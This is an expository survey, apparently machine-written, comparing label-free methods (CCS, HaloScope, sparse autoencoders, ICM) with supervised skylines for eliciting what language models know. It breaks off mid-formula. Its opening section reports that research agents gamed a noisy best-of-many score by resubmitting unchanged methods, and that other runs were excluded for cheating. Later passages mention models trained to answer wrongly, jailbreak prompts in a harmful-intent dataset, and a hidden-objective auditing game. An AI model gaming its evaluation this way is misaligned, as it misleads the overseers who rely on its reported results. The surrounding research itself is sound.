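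Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) designed a follow-up with some of these problems in mind. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, they used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. On each benchmark they computed the closed fraction, the gain over the untrained model divided by the distance from that model's score to a perfect score. The agents optimised the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. Because the geometric mean multiplies the fractions together, a method that gets 0.9 on three benchmarks and no improvement on a fourth scores 0, while an ordinary average would give 0.68.

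This discourages agents from improving one benchmark at the expense of another, but it also discards information. On three of the seven behaviours for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, no idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero. From that score alone, a reader can't tell whether an idea did nothing or helped on every benchmark but one.

The best agent score on each behaviour was the highest of roughly 150, and Chen and colleagues note that taking the maximum of noisy scores biases the result upwards. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of 0.05, the highest would overstate the truth by about 0.13 on average. Some agents exploited this by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score. Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs in which they detected this or other cheating.

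Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on data that the agents had never optimised for. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Because the hidden benchmark had helped to choose those methods, the researchers' final test was a separate audit in which a model faces adversarial conversations. The methods improved almost every behaviour in that audit. When the agents had optimised for only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise.

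## When a model trained on labels is not an upper bound

A labelled probe bounds a label-free one only within the same family of classifiers and on the same distribution of questions. From 2023 onwards, several experiments produced scores above a supervised skyline when one of these conditions failed. Some of these scores came from fine-tuning the language model on the same labels, and others from testing label-free methods on questions unlike the labelled ones.

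### Fine-tuned models and combined predictions

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the direct answers of GPT2-XL and GPT-J with those of a linear probe trained with labels on each model's last-layer activations. The questions came from BoolQ (yes-or-no questions people typed into a search engine), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false claims written by crowd workers). The table gives percentage accuracy.

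| Method | BoolQ, GPT2-XL | BoolQ, GPT-J | SciQ, GPT2-XL | SciQ, GPT-J | CREAK, GPT2-XL | CREAK, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 61.8 | 61.8 | 76.1 | 84.1 | 51.1 | 50.4 |
| Labelled probe | 62.9 | 62.5 | 78.8 | 88.6 | 63.5 | 71.0 |
| Both combined | – | 62.7 | 79.7 | 90.5 | – | 71.3 |

The probe beat the direct answer every time. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers and asked it directly. The fine-tuned model beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost to it by 1.7 on BoolQ. On SciQ, the headroom for GPT2-XL was 2.7 points with the probe as the skyline and 9.6 with the fine-tuned model.

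In a 2023 talk on *Cognitive Dissonance*, Casper said the probes beat direct answers because the probe had seen many examples of the task and the model had seen none. When both train on many examples, he said, the model tends to do better. He said the fine-tuned model also did better in unpublished experiments that replaced the supervised objective with a contrast-consistency one, like that of CCS. He gave no figures for these experiments, and BoolQ is an exception to the pattern he described.

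The last row of the table comes from a weighted average of the probe's probability and the model's own, with the weight chosen on 500 labelled examples. This average beat the probe in four of six cases. If a linear probe extracted everything the model could contribute, adding the model's own answer would not help. Liu and colleagues concluded that the activations also encode some of the information non-linearly.

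The gap between a labelled probe and the direct answer can also mislead. Some researchers had concluded from it that models "know" the truth and state something else. Liu and colleagues looked for questions on which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, and found few on BoolQ and SciQ. In most disagreements, either the probe or the model was unsure, and the probe's confidence matched its accuracy much better than the model's did. CREAK had more of the confident disagreements but also many probe errors. Liu and colleagues used only one prompt per dataset, and they thought a better prompt could change the pattern, especially on CREAK, where the direct answers were barely better than guessing. Some of the 20-point gap for GPT-J there may therefore reflect a bad prompt.

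### Models trained to give wrong answers

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes 96 "quirky" models, made by fine-tuning eight language models on twelve tasks each. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and makes a systematic error when it contains the name Bob. In the addition task, the model judges whether a sum is right. It should accept 34 + 21 = 55 when the prompt contains Alice and 34 + 21 = 65 when it contains Bob, because Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the correct sum.

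Mallen and colleagues had both the correct answer and Bob's answer to every question. They also had good reason to think the model could work out the correct answer, because it gave that answer to Alice. They ranked the questions in each task by difficulty (in the addition task, by the size of the smaller number) and called the top quarter hard and the bottom quarter easy. In the main test, they trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model only on easy questions that it answers honestly, and have to rely on the probe for other questions.

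Each probe's score was the share it recovered of the AUROC gap between a floor and a ceiling. The floor was a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, which had an AUROC of 0.53 when scored against the truth. The ceiling was a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, which had an AUROC of 0.87 on her hard questions. Each ratio used AUROCs averaged over models. On a task about who wrote which books, the floor and the ceiling were both 0.64, and the ratios ranged from −23.8 to 5.4.

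| Probe tested on Bob's hard questions | Training data | Labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Bob's prompts | Correct answers | 0.98 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | Correct answers | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression on the prompt alone | Alice's easy questions | Correct answers | 0.68 |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | None | 0.54 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | None | 0.54 |
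| PCA on contrast pairs | All questions | None | 0.36 |
| CCS | All questions | None | 0.15 |

The probe trained on correct labels in Bob's prompts nearly reached the ceiling, so the right answers were still readable while the model was giving wrong ones. A probe trained on labels from Alice's easy questions recovered about three quarters of the gap.

The label-free probes could have had an advantage, since they can train on the hard questions that nobody can label. But training on all the questions made both of them worse. Mallen and colleagues concluded that these methods do not benefit directly from being unsupervised. (They still used labels to decide which side of each probe meant "true".)

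CCS and PCA did have one advantage over the supervised probes, in that they rarely learned to detect the model's output instead of the correct answer. The two are the same in Alice's prompts, so a supervised probe can learn to detect either. Supervised probes on later layers sometimes learned to detect the output, and their predictions on Bob's prompts then matched Bob's errors. To avoid this problem, Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer whose AUROC on the training distribution was at least 95% as far above 0.5 as the best layer's. This rule requires labels only for questions from the training distribution.

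On addition, PCA without labels recovered 0.92 of the gap, compared with 0.87 for the best probe trained on Alice's labels. A label-free probe also came first on the sentiment and science tasks, by 0.04 or less. But the label-free probes were more sensitive to prompt wording. On Mistral 7B, when the wording varied, the share recovered by PCA dropped from 0.59 to 0.06 and that of CCS from 0.67 to −0.01, while logistic regression on contrast pairs went from 0.87 to 0.83.

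Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that flags prompts where the model's answer shouldn't be trusted. For each question, it lists the outputs of the probes on every layer. It fits a normal distribution to the lists for Alice's easy questions, then measures how far a new question's list is from that distribution (the Mahalanobis distance). It needs no examples of untruthful answers. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the type of probe.

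The highest figures came from supervised probes, which were trained on answers labeled true or false. With CCS and PCA, the AUROCs were 0.90 and 0.91. These two methods come closer to needing no labels, because reversing a probe's sign doesn't change the distance. But the detector still needs a set of questions on which people trust the model.

The detector did worse on three tasks in which the fine-tuned models hardly treated the two names differently, which suggests that it responds mostly to a change in how the model answers rather than to the name Bob. Its AUROC isn't comparable with the shares in the table, because the detector flags suspicious answers but doesn't supply the correct ones.

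### New kinds of question

A language model that is making up an answer tends to give a different answer each time it is asked. Semantic entropy measures this variation. The experimenter samples ten answers, groups the ones that mean the same thing, and computes −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the answers. With natural logarithms, the result is 0 if all ten answers mean "Paris" and 1.6 if they are split evenly between five cities.

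Kossen, Han and colleagues (*Semantic Entropy Probes*, 2024) trained linear probes to predict, from the activations for a single answer, whether its semantic entropy was high or low. Training these probes requires no reference answers. For comparison, they also trained linear accuracy probes on labels for whether the model's answer was correct.

Accuracy probes and label-free probes performed similarly when the test questions came from the training dataset. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the average difference ranged from 2.0 AUROC points in favour of the accuracy probes to 2.8 in favour of the label-free probes. On datasets absent from training, the label-free probes scored higher in all six combinations, by 2.2 to 10.5 points.

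Kossen and colleagues give two possible reasons. First, semantic entropy is a property of the model, so it may be easier to predict from the model's activations than correctness, which depends on outside facts and on noisy labels. Their probes did predict semantic entropy better than correctness. Second, an accuracy probe may learn features specific to its dataset, such as subjects on which the model does well. The first reason could also explain how a label-free probe can match a supervised one on familiar data. Each semantic entropy label is based on ten sampled answers, while each accuracy label is based on one.

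The probes still performed worse than measuring semantic entropy directly, which also needs no labels but requires ten extra answers to each question. In these tests, a labelled probe was therefore not an upper bound on label-free methods.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* compares supervised probes with a signal that needs no labels, the probability a model assigns to its own answer. It scores both with the prediction-rejection ratio, which discards answers one at a time, starting with the least certain, and reflects the average quality of those that remain. The ratio is a form of gap recovered, with a random order as the baseline and an oracle that discards the worst answers first as the skyline. A score of 1 matches the oracle, and 0 matches a random order.

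The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, each averaged over three test sets. The supervised probe, a small neural network on middle-layer activations, was the most robust of the probes tested.

| Answers | Method | Trained on the test dataset | Trained on a mix of other datasets | Trained on a different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (2 words on average) | Supervised probe | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
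| Short | Answer probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Long (37 words on average) | Supervised probe | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Long | Answer probability | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

For short answers, labels from the test dataset raised the score by 0.06, and labels from a different task lowered it by 0.22. On Gemma 2 9B, the answer probability scored 0.64 and beat this probe even on familiar data (0.58), though a probe that reads the model's attention reached 0.66. On new short-answer data, only two methods that used labels beat the answer probability, and they did so only on Llama and only after training on the mix of other datasets. They scored 0.59 and 0.61 against 0.57, and both are hybrids that include the answer probability.

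For long answers, the answer probability was no better than chance. Supervised probes learned something useful on familiar data, but it mostly didn't carry over to new data. Linear probes trained and tested on each dataset separately still worked, so the relationship between activations and correctness had changed from one dataset to another.

The long-answer scores also depend on what counts as a correct answer. The main experiments automatically scored whether an answer agreed with a reference text. When the researchers trained the same probe on grades from a language model, it scored 0.69 against such grades on a medical dataset and −0.08 against the automatic score. The skyline therefore bounds agreement with a particular grader, which is a weak guide to truth when two reasonable graders disagree this much.

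The hybrid that scored 0.61 on new short-answer data gives the answer probability more weight the further a question is from the training data. On familiar short-answer data it scored 0.66 on Llama, slightly above both the supervised probe and the answer probability. As with the combined predictions of Liu and colleagues, the supervised probe alone was not an upper bound.

Researchers can also use a probe trained on the target dataset to measure how well other probes transfer. *How well do truth probes generalise?* does this for Llama 2 13B, with about 1,500 probes trained on 18 datasets. The skyline for each dataset is the accuracy of the best probe trained on it, and each transferred probe's score is its accuracy divided by the skyline. In the middle and later layers, 36% of probes reached more than 80% of the skyline, and the best reached about 93% on average.

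These figures are higher than the share of the gap recovered would be, because the ratio doesn't subtract a baseline. On a yes-or-no dataset with a skyline of 90%, a probe with 72% accuracy recovers 80% of the skyline's accuracy but only 55% of the gap between guessing and the skyline. One reader objected to the metric on similar grounds, and the author replied that a random probe would do badly against the best probe on each dataset and that the skylines had looked sensible. The post also caps scores at 100%, which would hide any case where a transferred probe beat the skyline.

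### A label-free detector close to its oracle

Some label-free methods come close to a supervised oracle trained on the right data. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) trained a detector of false answers on a language model's own unlabelled answers.

1. For each answer, take the activations from one layer and subtract the average over all answers. Then find the k directions along which the results vary most.
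2. Give each answer a score, the average of its squared projections on these directions, each weighted by the direction's importance. The method assumes that false answers are a minority that lies further from the average, so it marks answers above a threshold as false.
3. Train a small neural network to separate the two groups, and use it on new answers.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, HaloScope reached an AUROC of 78.64 (out of 100) with Llama 2 7B. The supervised oracle, trained on the same answers with labels, reached 81.04. The best competing method, a version of CCS trained on the same answers, reached 67.95, so HaloScope closed 82% of the gap between that baseline and the oracle.

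But Du and colleagues reserved 100 labelled question-answer pairs to choose HaloScope's layer, number of directions k and threshold. They did not report how well a classifier trained on those pairs would do, although anyone who could tune HaloScope this way could also train one. Tuning on a few labels can improve an unsupervised method's results a lot, as it did for one of the parsers that Shi and colleagues tested.

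They also compared three places in each layer from which to take activations, and used the best for each model family in the main results. The best scores in that comparison are identical to the main results, so they appear to have chosen the place using the test data. On TruthfulQA, the best place scored 2.6 points higher than the next best for Llama 2 7B and 3.3 points higher for OPT 6.7B. The difference on Llama is about as large as the remaining gap to the oracle.

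Tuning doesn't explain all of HaloScope's lead over other methods. When Du and colleagues replaced its scoring step with CCS and tuned it on the same 100 pairs, the AUROC was 69.13, which is 9.5 points lower than HaloScope's.

The 2.4-point gap to the oracle is also too small to measure with this dataset. With about 200 test questions, an AUROC near 79 has a standard error of about 3 points if true and false answers are equally common. On a different random split, HaloScope scored 76.39. With 500 unlabelled answers instead of 512, it scored 75.50, and twelve fewer answers are unlikely to explain a three-point difference.

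The oracle's score may be too low to serve as an upper bound, because the oracle was trained on only about 500 labelled answers, and the labels came from an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer. An answer counted as true if its similarity was above 0.5. Some labels are probably wrong, which would lower the scores of both the oracle and HaloScope. HaloScope is clearly better than its competitors here, but the data don't support the stronger claim that it "matches the supervised upper bound". Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method is weaker when the unlabelled answers differ sharply from the test data.

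### Where the labels should come from

The right training data for a skyline depends on what the researcher wants to know. A researcher who wants to know whether the activations contain the answer in a readable form should train the supervised oracle on the test distribution. For the quirky models, the probe trained this way recovered 0.98 of the gap, which showed that a label-free method could in principle do much better than 0.54. But nobody could train that probe in the situation the experiment imitates, where labels for Bob's hard questions don't exist.

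To measure what a user loses by choosing a label-free method, we should compare it with a model trained on labels the user could actually get, such as those for easy questions or for a different task. In the quirky experiments, training on labels for Alice's easy questions recovered 0.75 of the gap, so a user of PCA or CCS would lose 0.21 of the gap, about half the loss measured against 0.98. For short answers from Llama 3.1, a user who had labels only from a different task would do better to ignore them and use the answer probability.

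This kind of comparator is not an upper bound, so a label-free method can legitimately recover more than 100% of the gap to it. Researchers should leave such scores uncapped and give the comparator every advantage the user would have. If the user can fine-tune the model, a linear probe may understate how much the labels help, as it did on SciQ. The choice of layer also matters. In the robustness study, probes on the middle and last layers differed by 0.06 on familiar data (0.58 against 0.52), but by 0.30 when the training data came from a different task. Choosing the layer by its score on familiar data could therefore produce a much weaker comparator than necessary.

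The practical comparison for HaloScope would be a classifier trained on the 100 labelled pairs, using cross-validation to choose its layer and settings. If that classifier scored near 79, the unlabelled answers would have added little.

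## Supervised dictionaries and fine-tuning as skylines for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained without labels to rewrite a language model's activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that the features will match concepts, such as a user's harmful intent, so that people can use them to monitor or steer the model. CCS and HaloScope each look for a single property, and labels for that property supply a skyline, but an SAE produces thousands of features at once, and nobody has a list of the ones it should find. Researchers have therefore compared SAEs on particular tasks with dictionaries built from labels, probes trained on labels, and fine-tuned models. The SAEs usually did worse. In many of these experiments, though, researchers also used labels to choose the SAE features, so the gap did not measure how much performance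 is lost by doing without labels.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single number in an activation vector tends to respond to several unrelated concepts, so inspecting the numbers one at a time explains little. SAEs rest on the idea that a model can represent a huge number of concepts, but that any one piece of text involves only a few of them. An SAE has a dictionary of m directions, d₁ to d_m, often many more than there are numbers in the activation vector. For an activation vector a, it computes a strength f_j for each feature and adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths:

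f_j = max(0, e_j·(a − b) + c_j)

â = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Here â is the reconstruction of a. The vectors e_j and b and the constants c_j are weights that the SAE learns along with the directions, which all have length 1. Training minimises

|a − â|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, so most strengths end up at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Suppose the SAE has to reconstruct the vector (3, 4). Two features along the axes can do it with strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. One feature pointing straight at (3, 4) needs a strength of only 5, for a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours a single feature for any combination that occurs often, whether it is one concept or two that tend to appear together.

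Later designs change how the SAE limits the number of active features. A Top-K SAE has no penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths. A gated SAE computes whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is.

The features come without names. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to add them. A language model reads texts on which a feature is strong and texts on which it is weak, then describes what the strong ones have in common. To check the description, a language model marks which new texts fit it, and the researcher compares these marks with the feature's strength on each text.

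### A dictionary built with labels

Reconstruction error and sparsity are easy to measure, but neither shows whether an SAE's features are useful. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) built a supervised dictionary to compare SAEs with. They used indirect object identification (IOI), a task that earlier researchers had worked out in detail. In this task, GPT-2 Small has to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The earlier work had found that the model's internal computation depends on three attributes: the name to be predicted (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two comes first.

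Makelov and colleagues computed the dictionary's feature for each value of each attribute by averaging the activations of all prompts with that value and subtracting the average over all prompts. Adding the three features that apply to a prompt to the overall average approximately reconstructs the prompt's activation.

Researchers can also use the features to edit the model's internal state. Suppose the average activation is (1, 1) over all prompts, (3, 1) over prompts where the answer is Mary and (1, 4) over those where it is Mike. The features are then (2, 0) for Mary and (0, 3) for Mike. To change Mary to Mike in a prompt with the activation (3.1, 1.2), a researcher subtracts the first feature and adds the second, which gives (1.1, 4.2). The model should then continue as if it had read about Mike.

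Makelov and colleagues used this dictionary as the reference point in three tests.

- Approximation. They replaced the model's activations with reconstructions and measured how much of its preference for the correct name survived. They also removed the reconstructions and checked whether the preference disappeared.
- Control. They changed one attribute by removing and adding a few features, then measured how often the model predicted the same word as it did with activations from a prompt that really had the new attribute.
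- Interpretability. They measured how closely the prompts that activated a feature matched a simple description, such as "the answer is Mary", and whether the model relied on the features that had good descriptions.

The supervised dictionary passes the third test by construction, so it is a useful skyline only for the first two. On approximation, SAEs trained on IOI prompts were clearly worse than the supervised dictionary, and SAEs trained on general web text were worse still. The table gives the results on control.

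| Dictionary | Features changed per edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Built with labels | 1 removed, 1 added | Over 80% agreement with the real change, wherever the attribute mattered enough to measure |
| SAE trained on IOI prompts | Up to 2, 4 or 6 | Could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the answer |
| SAE trained on general text | Often 32 or more | Had an effect only with very large edits, some of which removed nearly the whole reconstruction |
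| SAE trained on IOI prompts, with random directions that training could not change | Same test | About as good as the SAE trained on general text |

The last row is a baseline, and the SAEs trained on general text compare poorly with it. These are the SAEs a researcher would use on a task nobody has already worked out.

Some of the SAEs' failures resembled those of CCS, in that they found the more salient information first. In one part of the model, the answer and the repeated name affected the output about equally, but the SAEs learned features for individual answers and few for individual repeated names. The supervised features for the answers were slightly longer vectors, and this small difference was enough to affect what the SAEs learned. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the answer component of the activations, the SAEs found more of the repeated names. The SAEs also split the order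 of the two names, a yes-or-no attribute, into many features without a clear meaning.

Makelov and colleagues said they had not tuned the SAEs much. In *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) later called the first comparison unfair to SAEs and reported a more careful one. They used better training methods, limited each edit to swapping one feature for another, and tried four values of λ and 14 stages of training for each part of the model. Gated SAEs then came close to the supervised dictionary and sometimes beat it on accuracy, although their edits removed more of the original activation. Top-K SAEs mostly did better than gated ones, even with K fixed at 3 and no choice of training stage. In the 2025 conference version of the original paper, Makelov and colleagues call the supervised dictionary a "canonical skyline" and conclude that some SAEs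 trained on IOI prompts are about as good for editing. The title of a related workshop paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, states this more strongly.

The revised result shows that unlabelled training can produce a dictionary with suitable features, but it is weaker evidence that a researcher without labels could identify them. For each edit, the procedure chose whichever features brought the original activation closest to the target prompt's activation, so the chosen features could differ from prompt to prompt. The researchers also chose λ and the training stage by how close the edited activations came to the targets, and they set K = 3 because they knew that three attributes matter. When they instead based the choice on how well the features matched a named attribute, the edits were noticeably less accurate.

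The supervised dictionary is also not an upper bound. Each of its features has a fixed strength, while an SAE can vary a feature's strength from prompt to prompt. An SAE can therefore express everything the supervised dictionary can and more, so it's unsurprising that some SAEs scored above the skyline.

### Steering and detection in AxBench

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares SAEs with other methods on 500 concepts. In the detection task, a method has to distinguish generated texts that contain a concept from those that don't. In the steering task, Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, answers a question such as "where should I visit today?" while a method pushes it to include a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model then judges whether the answer is fluent, responds to the question and includes the concept.

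The methods differ in what they are told about a concept.

| Method | Task | Information about the concept |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | Both | Labelled texts, used to find the most predictive feature |
| Logistic regression on activations | Detection | Labelled texts |
| Bag of words, which uses only word counts | Detection | Labelled texts |
| Difference of means, the average activation with the concept minus the average without it | Both | Labelled texts |
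| Fine-tuning | Steering | Example answers that contain the concept |
| Prompting | Both | Only a description of the concept |

According to Peng and colleagues, four of the methods compared with the SAE, including logistic regression and prompting, were better at detecting concepts. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than the SAE at steering.

It might be acceptable for a method that trains without labels to lose to fine-tuning, which uses examples of the desired answers, but losing to prompting is harder to excuse because prompting needs no examples. Peng and colleagues point out that developers train language models to follow instructions, and mentioning a concept in an answer is an easy instruction. The result therefore provides little evidence about behaviour that a model can't produce on request.

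In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offered a partial rebuttal. They used a supervised procedure to choose SAE features and describe what each one does. On AxBench, steering with these features came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. This suggests that some of the original gap came from using the wrong features or descriptions, and that the dictionaries already contained better features. But the new procedure also uses labels, so this compares two supervised methods. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that, contrary to earlier work, very sparse SAEs may not be necessary for successful steering.

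### Linear probes as skylines and as competitors

Whether a labelled probe is a skyline for an SAE depends on how the researcher chooses the SAE's features. Suppose the researcher wants to detect texts about Italy and picks a feature by reading the descriptions. A probe trained on labelled texts is then a skyline, and its lead measures how much performance the researcher loses by working without labels. If the researcher instead tries every feature on labelled texts and keeps the best, both methods use the same labels. The probe is then an ordinary competitor, and if it does better, the raw activations were a better starting point than the SAE's features.

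Researchers who choose features without labels can overlook accurate ones. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989. Its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a researcher who searched the descriptions for Italy would have missed it.

For their main comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues did use labels to choose features. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They ran activations from Gemma 2 9B through public SAEs with between 16,000 and a million features. For each task, they kept the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared the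 results with those of five standard classifiers trained directly on the activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

To avoid giving SAE probes credit for lucky wins, Kantamneni and colleagues compared two imaginary researchers, one who could use only the standard classifiers and one who could also use SAE probes. Each picks the method with the best score on validation data, then looks at its test score. If SAE probes are useful, the second researcher should get higher test scores on average.

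| Condition | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples, balanced classes | The second researcher picked an SAE probe on 14 of 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average |
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe did no better than logistic regression |
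| Changed prompts | 8 tasks tested on altered text, such as a different language | Logistic regression usually did better than one SAE probe |

In the last two conditions, the validation data would have been misleading, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe. Under standard conditions, the two researchers' results could differ only on the 14 tasks where the second picked an SAE probe. On those tasks, the SAE probes did best on the validation data but, on average, slightly worse on the test data than the methods the first researcher picked.

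The failure on changed prompts is more surprising, since a probe that uses a few meaningful features might be expected to ignore accidents of the training data. In one task, a single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it responded to the English phrase and not to its translation. Keeping only the feature that a language model ranked most relevant raised AUROC on altered text by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the three tasks tested, much less than the drop caused by changing the text.

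An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. That study used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. On a random sample of the tasks, SAE probes beat the standard classifiers 2.2% of the time when they read only the last token and 19.6% of the time when they used the highest strength across the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues then gave the competitors access to the whole prompt too, with a probe that learns which tokens to weight most, and the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say they were "initially tricked by promising results" several times in this way. Oliver and colleagues had found the same problem with weak baselines in semi-supervised learning.

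In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result for probes that detect whether a user wants something harmful. The 4,046 training prompts included both harmful and ordinary requests. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, text meant to make the model comply. Other prompts looked harmful but contained an instruction that made them innocent, such as asking only how many words the prompt contained. The 3,850 prompts in the hardest test came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and instructions absent from the training data.

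A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B was nearly perfect even on the hardest test. The best single SAE feature could not even fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but its performance dropped on the hardest test. Smith and colleagues suspected that the SAEs had seen too little chat data, so they trained them further on conversations, which closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe. Because of this and other studies, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

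Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations did worse on the hardest test than probes trained on the original activations, so part of the gap comes from relevant information that the SAE discarded. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the rest came from flaws in the SAEs or from the model having no single concept of harmful intent.

A linear probe on the activations isn't a strict upper bound for SAE features, even though the SAE computes those features from the activations and so can't add information. The SAE sets negative strengths to zero, and this non-linear step lets a linear classifier on its features draw boundaries that a linear classifier on the activations can't. The linear probe led in these experiments, but better SAEs could reverse that. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward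 trend that was not statistically significant.

In a comment on the Google DeepMind report, Sam Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, a question that isn't specific to SAEs. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the report, replied that he would have accepted a slightly worse score, but that a large gap suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Marks's objection weakens the case against SAEs as descriptions of what a model represents, but not the practical advice that someone with labels should train a linear probe.

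### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that AxBench and the probing studies test only one use of SAEs, in which the researcher names a concept and the method has to detect or produce it. They think SAEs are better suited to finding concepts that the researcher would not have thought to name. For example, SAEs trained on news headlines yielded features such as "protests or actions of dissent" and "direct requests or demands", and a researcher who wants to know what makes people click on a headline can check which of these features predict clicks. A labelled probe cannot produce such a list, because someone has to think of a concept before labelling headlines for it.

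A skyline is still available for part of the task. Click counts are labels, so a classifier trained directly on headlines and clicks would estimate how well clicks can be predicted from the text. Comparing how well the chosen concepts predict clicks with how well the classifier does would measure how much of the predictable part the concepts capture, but not whether they are interesting or new.

Researchers can also look for a flaw in a dataset and check whether simpler methods find it. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmless prompts from harmful ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They removed this and other formatting differences before their main experiments. Removing them probably helped the linear probe more than the SAE, since a linear probe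 has more freedom to exploit them.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. An SAE feature that responded mainly to punctuation distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. They then ran an ordinary supervised probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it also responded most to punctuation. The probe therefore contained the clue too, but it's less clear that anyone would have noticed it there, since the researchers already knew what to look for. A fair test would give the two methods to different people who don't know the answer.

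SAE features also helped to find wrong labels. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one feature often marked sentences as ungrammatical when they were labeled grammatical, and many of these sentences did contain errors. Three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, and their vote differed from 25% of the dataset's labels. On the disputed sentences, the feature matched the vote much more often than a logistic regression trained on the original labels did. The two were about equally accurate over all the test sentences, so the feature must have done worse on the undisputed ones. Logistic regression could also identify many of the same wrong labels.

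Marks gave another example from an auditing game, in which researchers trained a hidden objective into a model and others tried to discover it. Searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs, but it requires access to that data, which an outside auditor may not have.

Marks expected most of the value of interpretability to come from problems in which the researcher knows which concept is causing trouble but has no labelled data that isolates it. His example was a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies and relies partly on gender. A person can read the descriptions of the SAE features the classifier uses and switch off the ones about gender, without any gender labels. A probe trained on gender labels would be a true skyline here. However, Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the example was easier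 than it had seemed.

Synthetic data allows a more direct test of discovery, because the experimenter chooses which features exist. The skyline is therefore 100% recovery, with no need to train an oracle. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance in the data. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than synthetic ones, but the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct its input fairly well while missing most of the features that produced it.

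## Unsupervised elicitation that matches gold labels, 2025

*Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), a label-free method, in June 2025. On two benchmarks, ICM matched training the same language model on gold labels, whereas CCS had closed about a quarter of the gap to its supervised skyline. On a third, ICM beat training on labels from human annotators. But the gold-label skylines used at most 2,560 examples, and many of the human labels were wrong, so both supervised models were weaker than they could have been.

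ICM works on pretrained language models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants. The model labels a set of examples itself, and researchers then put the labeled examples in its prompt or fine-tune it on them. They measure its accuracy on separate test questions.

### Scoring a set of labels

Each task asks whether a claim is true, for example the claim that a solution to a mathematical problem is correct. ICM looks for a set of labels D, covering many claims at once, with a high value of

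U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

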